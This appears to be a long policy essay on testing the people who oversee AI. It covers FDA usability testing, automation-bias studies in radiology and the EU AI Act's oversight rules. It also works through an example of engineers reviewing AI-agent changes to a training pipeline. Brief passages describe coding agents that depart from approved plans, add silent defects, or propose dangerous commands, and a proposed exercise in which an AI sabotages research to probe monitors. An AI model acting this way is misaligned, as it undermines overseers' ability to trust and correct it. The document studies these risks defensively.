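The company now has good evidence that people can operate the program and understand its label. But if the program worked properly in every test case, the company does not know whether a radiologist would find a cancer that the program left unmarked. She may know from the label that it misses one cancer in ten, but not which ones. To find them, she has to examine the unmarked areas as carefully as she would without the program, and then trust her own judgement over its output.

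Overlooking an unmarked cancer seems to be a use error, even if the company might argue that it is a device failure. FDA's definition of use error excludes only results caused solely by device failure, and the radiologist is there to read the whole image. Since a missed cancer could cause serious harm, reading an unmarked image looks like a critical task. In the draft guidance, FDA supports this view by asking manufacturers to assess the risks of how users interpret results, but in the appendix on usability it does not ask them to test users with wrong outputs.

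### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have run such tests outside the approval process. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, though the researchers had only simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

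*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read 20 cases both with and without AI, and in some cases the AI had flagged a harmless feature of a blood vessel.

The table shows how readers in both studies did by experience. The mammography figures come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

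| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the advice was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly. Very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly, and more than half of their ratings were still wrong. Comparing these results with those under correct advice probably overstates the harm relative to working alone, because correct advice may have raised scores. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer.

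The brain scan study compares the same readers with and without AI, and its most experienced readers seem to have resisted the false findings completely. But each experience group had only three people, who made 30 readings of these scans in total, so three different experts might have done worse. The type of error may also matter, because a false finding points to a particular blood vessel, and an expert can examine that vessel and dismiss the finding.

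When an AI tool misses a finding, it gives the reader nothing to examine. In July 2026 Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published a pilot study of how AI errors affect mammogram readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercially available AI tool. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 cases in which it had raised a false alarm.

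Without AI, the median reader found 71 per cent of the missed cancers (about ten of the 14). With AI, the figure fell to 39 per cent (five or six). Eye-tracking cameras showed that with AI, readers' eyes rested on parts of these images slightly less often (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI) and for slightly less time. These differences are small, so reduced searching may not explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

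False alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these cases with AI, compared with 21 per cent without it. Perhaps the tool's low scores reassured them. It marked three areas on one normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that mammogram without AI, but only two did with it.

Everyone read the cases without AI first, so other changes between the rounds could have contributed to the results. Two-thirds of the cases also contained a cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. But the study used a real tool that made real mistakes, so it is better evidence about actual products than the 2023 study of a simulated system.

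Chen's team advises developers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. This is hard to do by changing the threshold alone, because lowering it catches more cancers but also marks more harmless areas. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### What such a test adds to validation

A reader study normally includes some cases that the AI gets wrong, but an overall score can hide how people handle them. Suppose the invented mammography program misses 20 of 200 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 80 per cent of both the cancers it marks and those it misses. With the program, they find 90 per cent of those it marks but only 48 per cent of those it misses, the same 32-point fall as in Chen's study.

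| | Found without the program | Found with the program |
|---|---|---|
| 180 cancers the program marks | 144 | 162 |
| 20 cancers the program misses | 16 | About 10 |
| All 200 | 160 (80%) | About 172 (86%) |

The program helps radiologists find about 12 more cancers, which is a good reason to use it. But if a hospital relied on its radiologists to catch the program's misses, they would catch only about half of them. The company would discover this only by scoring the 20 cases separately. One of the editorials published with Chen's study similarly argued for evaluating complete diagnostic systems rather than algorithms alone.

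The score without AI also provides a fair target. It would be unreasonable to require radiologists to catch 90 per cent of the cancers the program misses if they find only 80 per cent of those cancers on their own. A manufacturer could instead try to show that radiologists find about as many of them with the program as without it. The readers in Chen's study would have failed this demanding standard.

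Testers should record what kind of mistake each participant makes. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with a simulated AI, compared each decision with both the correct answer and the AI's suggestion. A radiologist who gives the same wrong answer as the AI has probably followed it, while one who gives a different wrong answer has probably made her own mistake. The researchers also took account of earlier experience with AI tools, after a senior radiologist told them that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software. Someone with that history might do well in a test by distrusting everything the program marks, so the test should also include cases in which the AI is right.

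Explanations need the same kind of test. A program might display a heat map of the areas that influenced its result. The map could help a radiologist see that the program had reacted to a harmless shadow, but it could also make a wrong result more convincing. FDA's draft warns that poorly designed explanations can significantly mislead users and asks manufacturers to validate the explanations they provide.

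Choosing how often the AI should be wrong is harder. Serious errors may be too rare to turn up in a test by chance, so testers have to include more of them than users would normally meet. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the 2023 study and 28 of 60 in Chen's. Participants who notice several errors may become more alert than they would be at work, where months could pass between serious mistakes. But they may also take less care, because they know that no patient depends on their answers. The catch rate in a test therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in a clinic, though it is still a warning if the same readers score much lower with the AI than without it.

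Adding these cases need not put anyone at risk, because researchers can use old images with known diagnoses. They should tell participants how accurate the program usually is, as its label would, but not which cases it gets wrong. Results by experience level are also important, because a hospital's newest staff may use software that its most experienced radiologists tested.

### When the manufacturer updates the model

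A catch rate applies to the version of the software that people used in the test. Manufacturers often want to improve a model after it goes on sale, for example by retraining it on images from a new scanner. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes its changes in advance and asks FDA to authorise them along with the device. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the manufacturer can then update the software without submitting a new marketing application for each change the plan covers.

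FDA published its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), issued the current version in August 2025. RAPS (2024) reported that the 2024 version added a section on tracking software versions. These plans are sensible because requiring a new review for every small improvement could leave patients with an outdated model.

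The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the main safeguards. An approved device must remain safe and effective after the change, and the plan sets performance requirements and provides for labelling or notification. The summary does not mention a new test of users' understanding. A manufacturer could include such a test in its plan, and it still has to validate its design. But if the screen looks the same, as in FDA's lesion-detection example, the manufacturer may see little reason to repeat the human factors test.

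An update can make the model more accurate and still lead to more missed cancers. Suppose the old version of the mammography program misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, 80 of them in dense breast tissue. Radiologists know this and search dense tissue carefully, so they catch 80 per cent of the program's misses there but only 20 per cent elsewhere. They overlook 16 cancers in dense tissue and 16 elsewhere, or 32 in all.

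The new version misses 60 cancers, ten in dense tissue and 50 elsewhere. If the radiologists keep their old habits, they overlook two of those in dense tissue and 40 of those elsewhere. The program misses 40 per cent fewer cancers than before, but the number that neither it nor the radiologists catch has risen from 32 to 42. This example assumes that radiologists confirm every cancer the program marks, and its catch rates are invented. Telling radiologists only that accuracy has improved would not help them, but describing the new pattern of errors might.

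The company could check this without repeating the whole validation test. It could collect cases on which the old and new versions disagree, particularly cancers that only the new version misses, and ask experienced users of the old version to read them with the new one. FDA already allows a retest to focus on the changed part of an interface. The same could apply to a change in the model's errors, and the change control plan could specify when such a retest is necessary. Malek reports in *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* that FDA has asked for public comment on both human-AI interaction and what should trigger a reassessment.

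### Devices that use generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, will make it harder to test users on a fixed set of errors. The same question can produce different answers, and the model may change continuously after release, as Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* notes. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August to ask how it should regulate such devices, but the paper is not guidance and does not change the rules.

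According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, one idea in the paper is to assess a device's competence much as hospitals evaluate and credential clinicians. The assessment would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. The benchmarks would test only the software, so they could not show whether doctors notice a fluent but wrong answer. The clinical stage could show this if it recorded both how often the device made mistakes and how doctors responded to them.

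Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) says that FDA's paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm relying on an incorrect output could cause. A manufacturer might argue that its device is low-risk because a doctor reviews every answer. FDA could then ask the manufacturer to measure how often doctors catch wrong answers from the version of the model it intends to sell.

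## Proposals to test the people who oversee AI

In its draft guidance on AI, the FDA asks device manufacturers to demonstrate that users understand their products. The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of AI. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration, but it does not require anyone to test the overseers. Researchers have proposed several ways to test them. Like the FDA tests, each proposal must specify who takes the test and on what, which standard they must meet, who runs the test, and what happens if they fail.

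### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Each system must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

A provider could argue that a clear manual and a stop button are enough to enable the oversight Article 14 requires, even if no overseer has understood the manual. The article does not specify how much overseers must understand or who should check. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule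 does not specify how to establish their competence. Because the article concerns systems in use, it also does little about engineers who supervise the training of a model that has no customers yet.

These rules do not apply yet, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's research service updated in October 2026. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

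The standards matter because the law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to them. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN says it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. The international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists as a draft with comments due by 16 February 2026. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency offers practical recommendations (AESIA, 2025).

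If the final European standard accepts training records as proof of understanding, few providers will have a legal reason to test overseers.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist. An auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". This is quick and cheap, but a radiologist who had attended a talk on automation bias would satisfy the second item even if she then accepted the software's next wrong suggestion.

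The other is an experiment in which real overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. This resembles FDA's device test, except that the system has to go wrong during the session. Researchers could also compare arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps overseers more.

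Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are expensive and require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. They add that results from one setting may not carry over to another, because supervising an autonomous vehicle requires long periods of attention, while checking a hiring system may require ethical judgement. They also say it is unclear how often to repeat an experiment, such as after each software update or change of staff.

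FDA has found workable answers to similar problems. Small samples and written rationales keep costs down. Each manufacturer tests its own product with that product's users and can limit a retest to what a modification affects.

These answers only partly suit AI oversight. A pump manufacturer can test one design and sell it to thousands of hospitals, but two employers that buy the same hiring system may give their overseers different training, workloads and authority. The provider could test the interface with typical overseers before selling the system, and each employer could then run a shorter check on its own staff.

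Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer. To score whether an overseer caught an unfair decision, testers need a definition of fairness, and no system can satisfy all the competing definitions at once. A test could start with errors that nobody disputes, such as a hiring system's rejection of an applicant for lacking a degree that is listed on her CV.

As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be better to decide when to require an experiment by the severity of possible harm, which FDA uses to choose critical tasks.

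### The Dagstuhl framework

Langer and 19 colleagues also proposed a broader framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Oversight is effective, under this framework, if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer who understands a system perfectly but has no authority to stop it would therefore not be effective.

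Effective oversight can be defined more or less strictly. At a minimum, a person takes over when the AI fails. A stricter definition also requires the person to catch bad outputs. The strictest requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone, so the person has to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone.

The framework also distinguishes overseers by role. In its example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual results, while clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the software's accuracy. A test for radiologists could use single scans with wrong results, but a test for safety officers would need to show weeks of results in which accuracy slowly falls.

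When an overseer fails such a test, the framework can help explain why. Overseers need access to the relevant information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the ability to act and an intervention that will work in the circumstances. If a safety officer misses a fall in accuracy, the dashboard may not have shown it, or she may have overlooked it or mistaken it for normal variation. More training in how the model works might help her interpret the fall correctly, but it would not fix a dashboard that doesn't show it.

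Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that responsibility could be unclear between two designated overseers. Article 14's two-person rule for biometric matches could have the same weakness. But the template only documents how oversight is supposed to work, and Gaube and colleagues list testing whether it meets legal requirements as an unsolved problem.

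### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask how much an overseer must understand for oversight to be meaningful. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and divide it into three abilities:

- **Verification:** finding contradictions and unsupported steps in the AI's output, however fluent it is.
- **Reconstruction:** working out the reasoning behind a result under time pressure, without an AI summary.
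- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when to stop the task and call for help.

Strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, just as a high score on one of a drug label's primary messages cannot offset a failure on another.

What people have to know depends on their job. A software developer has to understand the code's assumptions and how it can fail, but does not have to memorise syntax. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that adequate understanding depends on the person, the thing to be understood and the purpose. It adds that a repository containing the answer is only a resource until people can use it. A company with thorough AI-written documentation could therefore still have nobody who understands its code.

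Lin and colleagues want institutions to check understanding without AI assistance. A developer might diagnose a bug that testers have planted, or a doctor might review a patient's chart that contains a deliberate error. FDA instead lets participants use whatever help they would have in real use, such as a manual or a label. If overseers normally work with an AI assistant, a test without it will underestimate how well they do in ordinary work, but overseers also have to cope when the assistant is unavailable or wrong.

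The checks would be short and periodic, because people lose understanding when AI does their reasoning for them and might later fail a test they once passed. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI weakened their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without making them significantly more efficient on average. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires. Users may also approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop reading them closely.

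If overseers cannot reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues say the institution should redesign how they work with the AI, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it, rather than simply send them for more training. Like FDA, Lin and colleagues look for faults in the design before blaming the user.

However, they do not say where the minimum lies. They argue that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a critical point, but report no experiment that locates such a point. Their proposal can work even if oversight deteriorates gradually, because an institution can choose a minimum, much as drug sponsors choose 90 per cent, and justify it by the harm a mistake could do.

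### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues add an independent examiner and a fixed consequence for failure to this idea. Their comprehension audits would cover the companies developing the most capable AI. Auditors working inside the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study its code, results and history. They then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

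The examination requires three levels of understanding. Staff need a thorough grasp of the design, code and process, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They need to know only as much about the model's internal workings as the industry generally does.

A team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer questions about it. This suits collaborative research, but a team could pass even if the manager who approves its releases understands very little. Less serious gaps, such as those left by a departed colleague, can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline to close them. A single critical gap fails the team. The team must then pause development, and the company must hold back any release that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority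 to release anything. Teams can appeal, and the company may not discipline individuals for a failed audit.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built software that runs experiments and promotes the best result. The team lead explains the design well and says the software excludes any run that stops early. A colleague reads the code and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever won, and the team fails.

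In the second case, an engineer repeated a benchmark test after an odd result and used only the second run. The engineer never found the cause of the odd result and cannot justify discarding the first run, but knows what happened and what remains unexplained. The team passes with recommendations because the auditors treat this as poor scientific judgement rather than poor understanding. That verdict is debatable, because FDA's label studies test whether people can apply what they have read, and a participant who knows the facts but draws the wrong conclusion would get the answer wrong.

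Auditors can miss problems because they examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Seventeen passes in a row would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 16 per cent. That is little better than the 18 per cent limit from a device test in which all 15 participants make no errors.

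The evidence that engineers are paying less attention is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 per cent. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for code with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other code. This suggests less careful review, but reviewers also leave fewer comments when they find fewer problems.

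Nobody has piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial of at least 22 audits, without binding pauses. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, excluding onboarding and setting up access. A large AI company could easily spare the staff time, but a small firm using a hiring system might not be able to.

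One of the trial's success criteria is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90 per cent of their ratings. This criterion is weak if nearly everyone passes, because two auditors who each passed a random 95 per cent of topics would still agree about 90 per cent of the time. The paper acknowledges that if the trial found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. Planting some errors would help to distinguish the two.

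The table compares the proposals with the FDA tests.

| Test or proposal | Who is tested | On what | Standard | Run by | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device test | Representative users | Critical tasks | No numerical pass mark | Manufacturer | Find the cause, redesign, retest |
| FDA label test | General public, including weak readers | Main label messages | Target set in advance | Sponsor | Revise the label or justify the miss |
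| Article 14 | Nobody | No test | Overseers "enabled" to understand | Nobody | Not specified |
| Langer and colleagues, experiment | Real overseers | Catching and correcting bad outputs | Not yet agreed | People trained in user research | Not specified |
| Gaube and colleagues | Nobody (a planning template) | Roles, monitoring and intervention | Less frequent or less severe harm | Developers, users or auditors | Revise the oversight plan |
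| Lin and colleagues | People accountable for AI-assisted work | Verification, reconstruction, boundaries | A minimum for each role, without a number | The institution | Redesign the work, narrow the role or reassign responsibility |
| Bodkin and colleagues | The team behind a piece of AI research | Design, code, process and results | Someone can answer on each key aspect | Independent auditors | Pause until the team understands |

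FDA's device test uses people to find faults in a product, so a failure is usually fixed by improving the product. A comprehension audit looks for gaps in what a team knows about its own product. The team can close a gap by studying, but it may find that the system is too complicated for anyone to understand and has to be simplified.

### The case against relying on overseers

Some critics think people are so poor at oversight that testing them addresses the wrong problem. Ben Green made an influential version of this argument in a 2022 paper on government algorithms. Gaube and colleagues cite it to argue that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible for people, and that having an overseer can create an illusion of control. An institution can then use a flawed system because a person is nominally in charge, and blame that person when something goes wrong. On this view, the institution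 should have to justify the system itself by showing that it would be acceptable even if the overseer caught nothing.

Overseers can make results worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. An overseer catches 40 of the 100 errors but also overrides 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, adding 99 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 159. The experiments with radiologists showed that even specialists often accept wrong advice. A test could make matters worse, because the institution could point to a certificate even though its overseers may be less alert at work than they were in the test.

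This is a strong argument against using oversight to excuse a bad system, and FDA's order of remedies reflects the same priority. But the argument also supports testing, because without a test that includes both right and wrong outputs, the institution would not know that its overseer was adding errors. If the overseer failed the test, the institution could no longer cite human review to justify using the system. Lin and colleagues accept this consequence, since they would take responsibility away from people who cannot exercise it.

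Justifying the system also requires people who understand it well enough to judge whether the evidence is sound and whether it still applies after an update. If AI designed the system and wrote much of the evidence for it, an institution that does not test people cannot be sure that anyone understands it that well.

### Leaving the review to AI

Another objection is that AI will review AI's work better than people can. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Automated tools might catch more errors than people do, or catch them more cheaply. They can monitor AI agents continuously, and agents leave detailed logs to inspect. More capable models may also make fewer errors. An AI reviewer could check every change, whereas comprehension auditors would sample a few dozen projects a year.

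Chan and colleagues note that programmers who moved from assembly code to higher-level languages could build more complicated programs and still get roughly the behaviour they wanted. Few developers now read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and software is not obviously worse for it. AI-written code might become another layer that people can safely ignore.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that even some groups trying to fully automate AI research regard safety as unsolved. They would keep human oversight until a company can make a strong safety case for removing it, similar to those FDA asks for on infusion pumps. They also point out that people have to understand the code of the systems that monitor AI. The compiler comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer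 has already made precise, while an AI agent often has to decide what a vague request means. A second model reviewing the agent's work might misread the request in the same way and approve the result.

It would be unfair to demand proof that AI review is adequate without demanding the same of human review. Evidence that AI catches more flaws overall also doesn't show that human review is unnecessary. Suppose a project has 100 serious flaws, and an AI reviewer finds 95 while a human finds 60. The human helps if those 60 include any of the five the AI missed, and adds nothing otherwise. To find out, a company would have to test the AI alone and the AI and human together on the same work.

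Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise in which a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage. The exercise could also include the human staff. If they caught no flaws that the AI reviewer missed, the company could reasonably stop asking them to read every line of code. They would instead need to know what kinds of flaw the AI reviewer tends to miss and when to stop work even if it has approved the code.

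## A worked validation test for engineers overseeing an AI-designed system

A company could adapt FDA's device test to find out what its staff can catch. The following example is invented, as are its numbers, except those taken from studies. Five engineers at an AI company approve changes to a training pipeline, the software that prepares data, trains a model on it and evaluates the result. AI agents wrote most of the pipeline and propose about 150 changes a week, so each engineer reviews about 30. Each change needs only one approval to take effect, and a new version of the pipeline goes live every week.

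All the users here are employees, so the test would fall under FDA's exception for employee participants. All five engineers do the same work, so they form a single user group. A manager who decides whether to release a model would belong to another group and need a different test. The company cannot reach FDA's minimum of 15 participants, but it can test every user.

### What developers understand of code that AI wrote

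In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

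Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the assistant. Four developers who had the AI write all the code averaged 39 per cent. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 computer science students on their own code. The students built a simple web game, either with an agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about what they had built. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question. It did not appear in questions about how the website would change if someone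 altered a piece of code, though each student answered at most three of these.

Other experiments have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI, mainly among people who had used it to explain concepts. None of these experiments can show how well five experienced engineers know their own pipeline, so the company has to test them.

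### Harms and critical tasks

As with a device, the company starts by asking what an engineer could get wrong and how much harm could follow. In this example the analysis produces four critical tasks:

| Critical task | Example of a seeded fault | Possible harm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a corrupted evaluation | A rewritten filter lets test questions into the training data | The company releases a model because of a false score | Rejects the change and explains its effect on the score |
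| Predict the effect of a change | A change described as a speed-up also alters which data the model sees most often | The model learns behaviour that nobody intended | States the effect before running the change |
| Decide to halt | A safety monitor has crashed, but the dashboard still shows its last normal reading | Training continues unmonitored | Halts the run within ten minutes |
| Restore a safe version | The rollback command restores the code but not the altered data | The fault remains after everyone thinks it has gone | Restores both and confirms it |

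The testers prepare three faults for each task, or 12 in all. They know the right answers because they planted the faults. Speed counts only for halting, where a delay could do harm.

Interviews with developers can help the testers choose faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. These users rarely watched an agent while it worked, and many relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They assumed that the agent had followed the plan they had approved, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. The testers could choose faults that these shortcuts would miss. One change could depart from its approved plan, another could be wrong but pass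 every automated test, and a third could do something that its summary leaves out.

Not everyone takes these shortcuts. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." A test would show whether that developer catches more faults than those who take the shortcuts.

### A realistic workload, with the usual tools

For one week, the company pauses real changes and gives each engineer the usual queue of 30 changes in a copy of the pipeline. Twenty-four are sound and six contain faults, three for each of the first two tasks. The engineers work alone because a change needs only one approval. They know that the queue contains faults but not how many. Each engineer then spends half a day on exercises in halting and restoring. Some of the training runs in these exercises are healthy, so an engineer who halts everything also fails.

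The review queue in the test has to be as long as it is in ordinary work. Reviewers get less careful when they have more to review, so a shorter queue would make the results too good. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) felt more pressure to review quickly.

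Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with a seeded fault. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

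By the counts in that report, the testers would also have added little to the checker. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Engineers responsible for a pipeline would probably do better, but the company should not assume this.

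During the test, the engineers should have the AI reviewer they use every day, just as participants in a device test may consult the manual. But if the reviewer catches most of the faults, an engineer who simply repeats its verdicts will do well. At least half of the faults in the queue should therefore be ones the reviewer missed. The testers can find some by running the reviewer on a larger set beforehand. In one halting exercise, the testers should switch off all the AI tools, because the engineers may have to halt a run when those tools have failed.

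The engineers may not use AI during the interviews, and the testers have to enforce that rule. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used it anyway. About 25 per cent still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. In later rounds, the researchers recorded participants' screens to check compliance.

### From a missed fault to a simpler filter

Observers record what each engineer opens, runs and decides. They also ask for a confidence rating with every approval, because people can be confident in a wrong decision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made an automated check fail, but they often missed silent defects, which passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Some ran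 only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and others saw such evidence but misread it.

These mistakes need different remedies, so the interviewer has to find out which one occurred. Suppose three of the five engineers approved the rewritten filter, which should keep test questions out of the training data. The recordings show that two of them ran the automated tests, which passed, and that the third read only the agent's summary. A fourth engineer rejected the filter and says in her interview that she happened to recognise a test question in a sample of the data. All five say they could not follow the filter's code, which has 1,400 lines and handles each of a dozen file formats differently.

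Under FDA's order of remedies, the company should first change the design. It could have the agents replace the 1,400-line filter with a simpler one of about 100 lines that converts every file to one format and then compares the text. As a protective measure, it could plant marked questions in the raw data and block training if any get past the filter. A course on contaminated evaluations would come last, because engineers who took it would still have to read all the filter's code.

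Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code. This is only a correlation, and better programmers may have given the agent clearer requests. The company can check the effect by testing the engineers on the new filter. It will need a new fault, because all five engineers know about the old one and the company has no others to test. A pump manufacturer, by contrast, can recruit another 15 nurses for a retest.

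Another remedy may be to change how the engineers work. If they catch most faults on Monday and few on Friday, they could approve fewer, larger steps, since telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help much. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. This suggests that they look at plans more closely. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. But 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and approving a plan would not catch a bug that the agent introduces while carrying it out.

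### The cost in performance

An engineer might object that simpler code makes the pipeline worse. Agents may write complicated code because it runs faster or handles more cases, and a company that insists on code people can follow could fall behind one that does not. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that careful human review of agents' code takes too much effort and that people end up approving code without really checking it. It proposes that a second agent review the code and that people step in only when the agent is unsure or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

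The simpler filter might take five hours to process the data instead of two. But the company can limit the slowdown, because the critical tasks depend on a small part of the pipeline: the filter, the evaluation, the monitors, and the controls for halting and restoring. The code that does most of the calculation can stay complicated, because the evaluation, if it works, would reveal many of the faults in that code.

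That condition is also a reason to simplify. The company measures performance with its evaluation, so if nobody can tell whether the evaluation is sound, the company can't know whether the complicated version performs better. The faulty filter would have looked like an improvement because it ran faster and the model's score went up.

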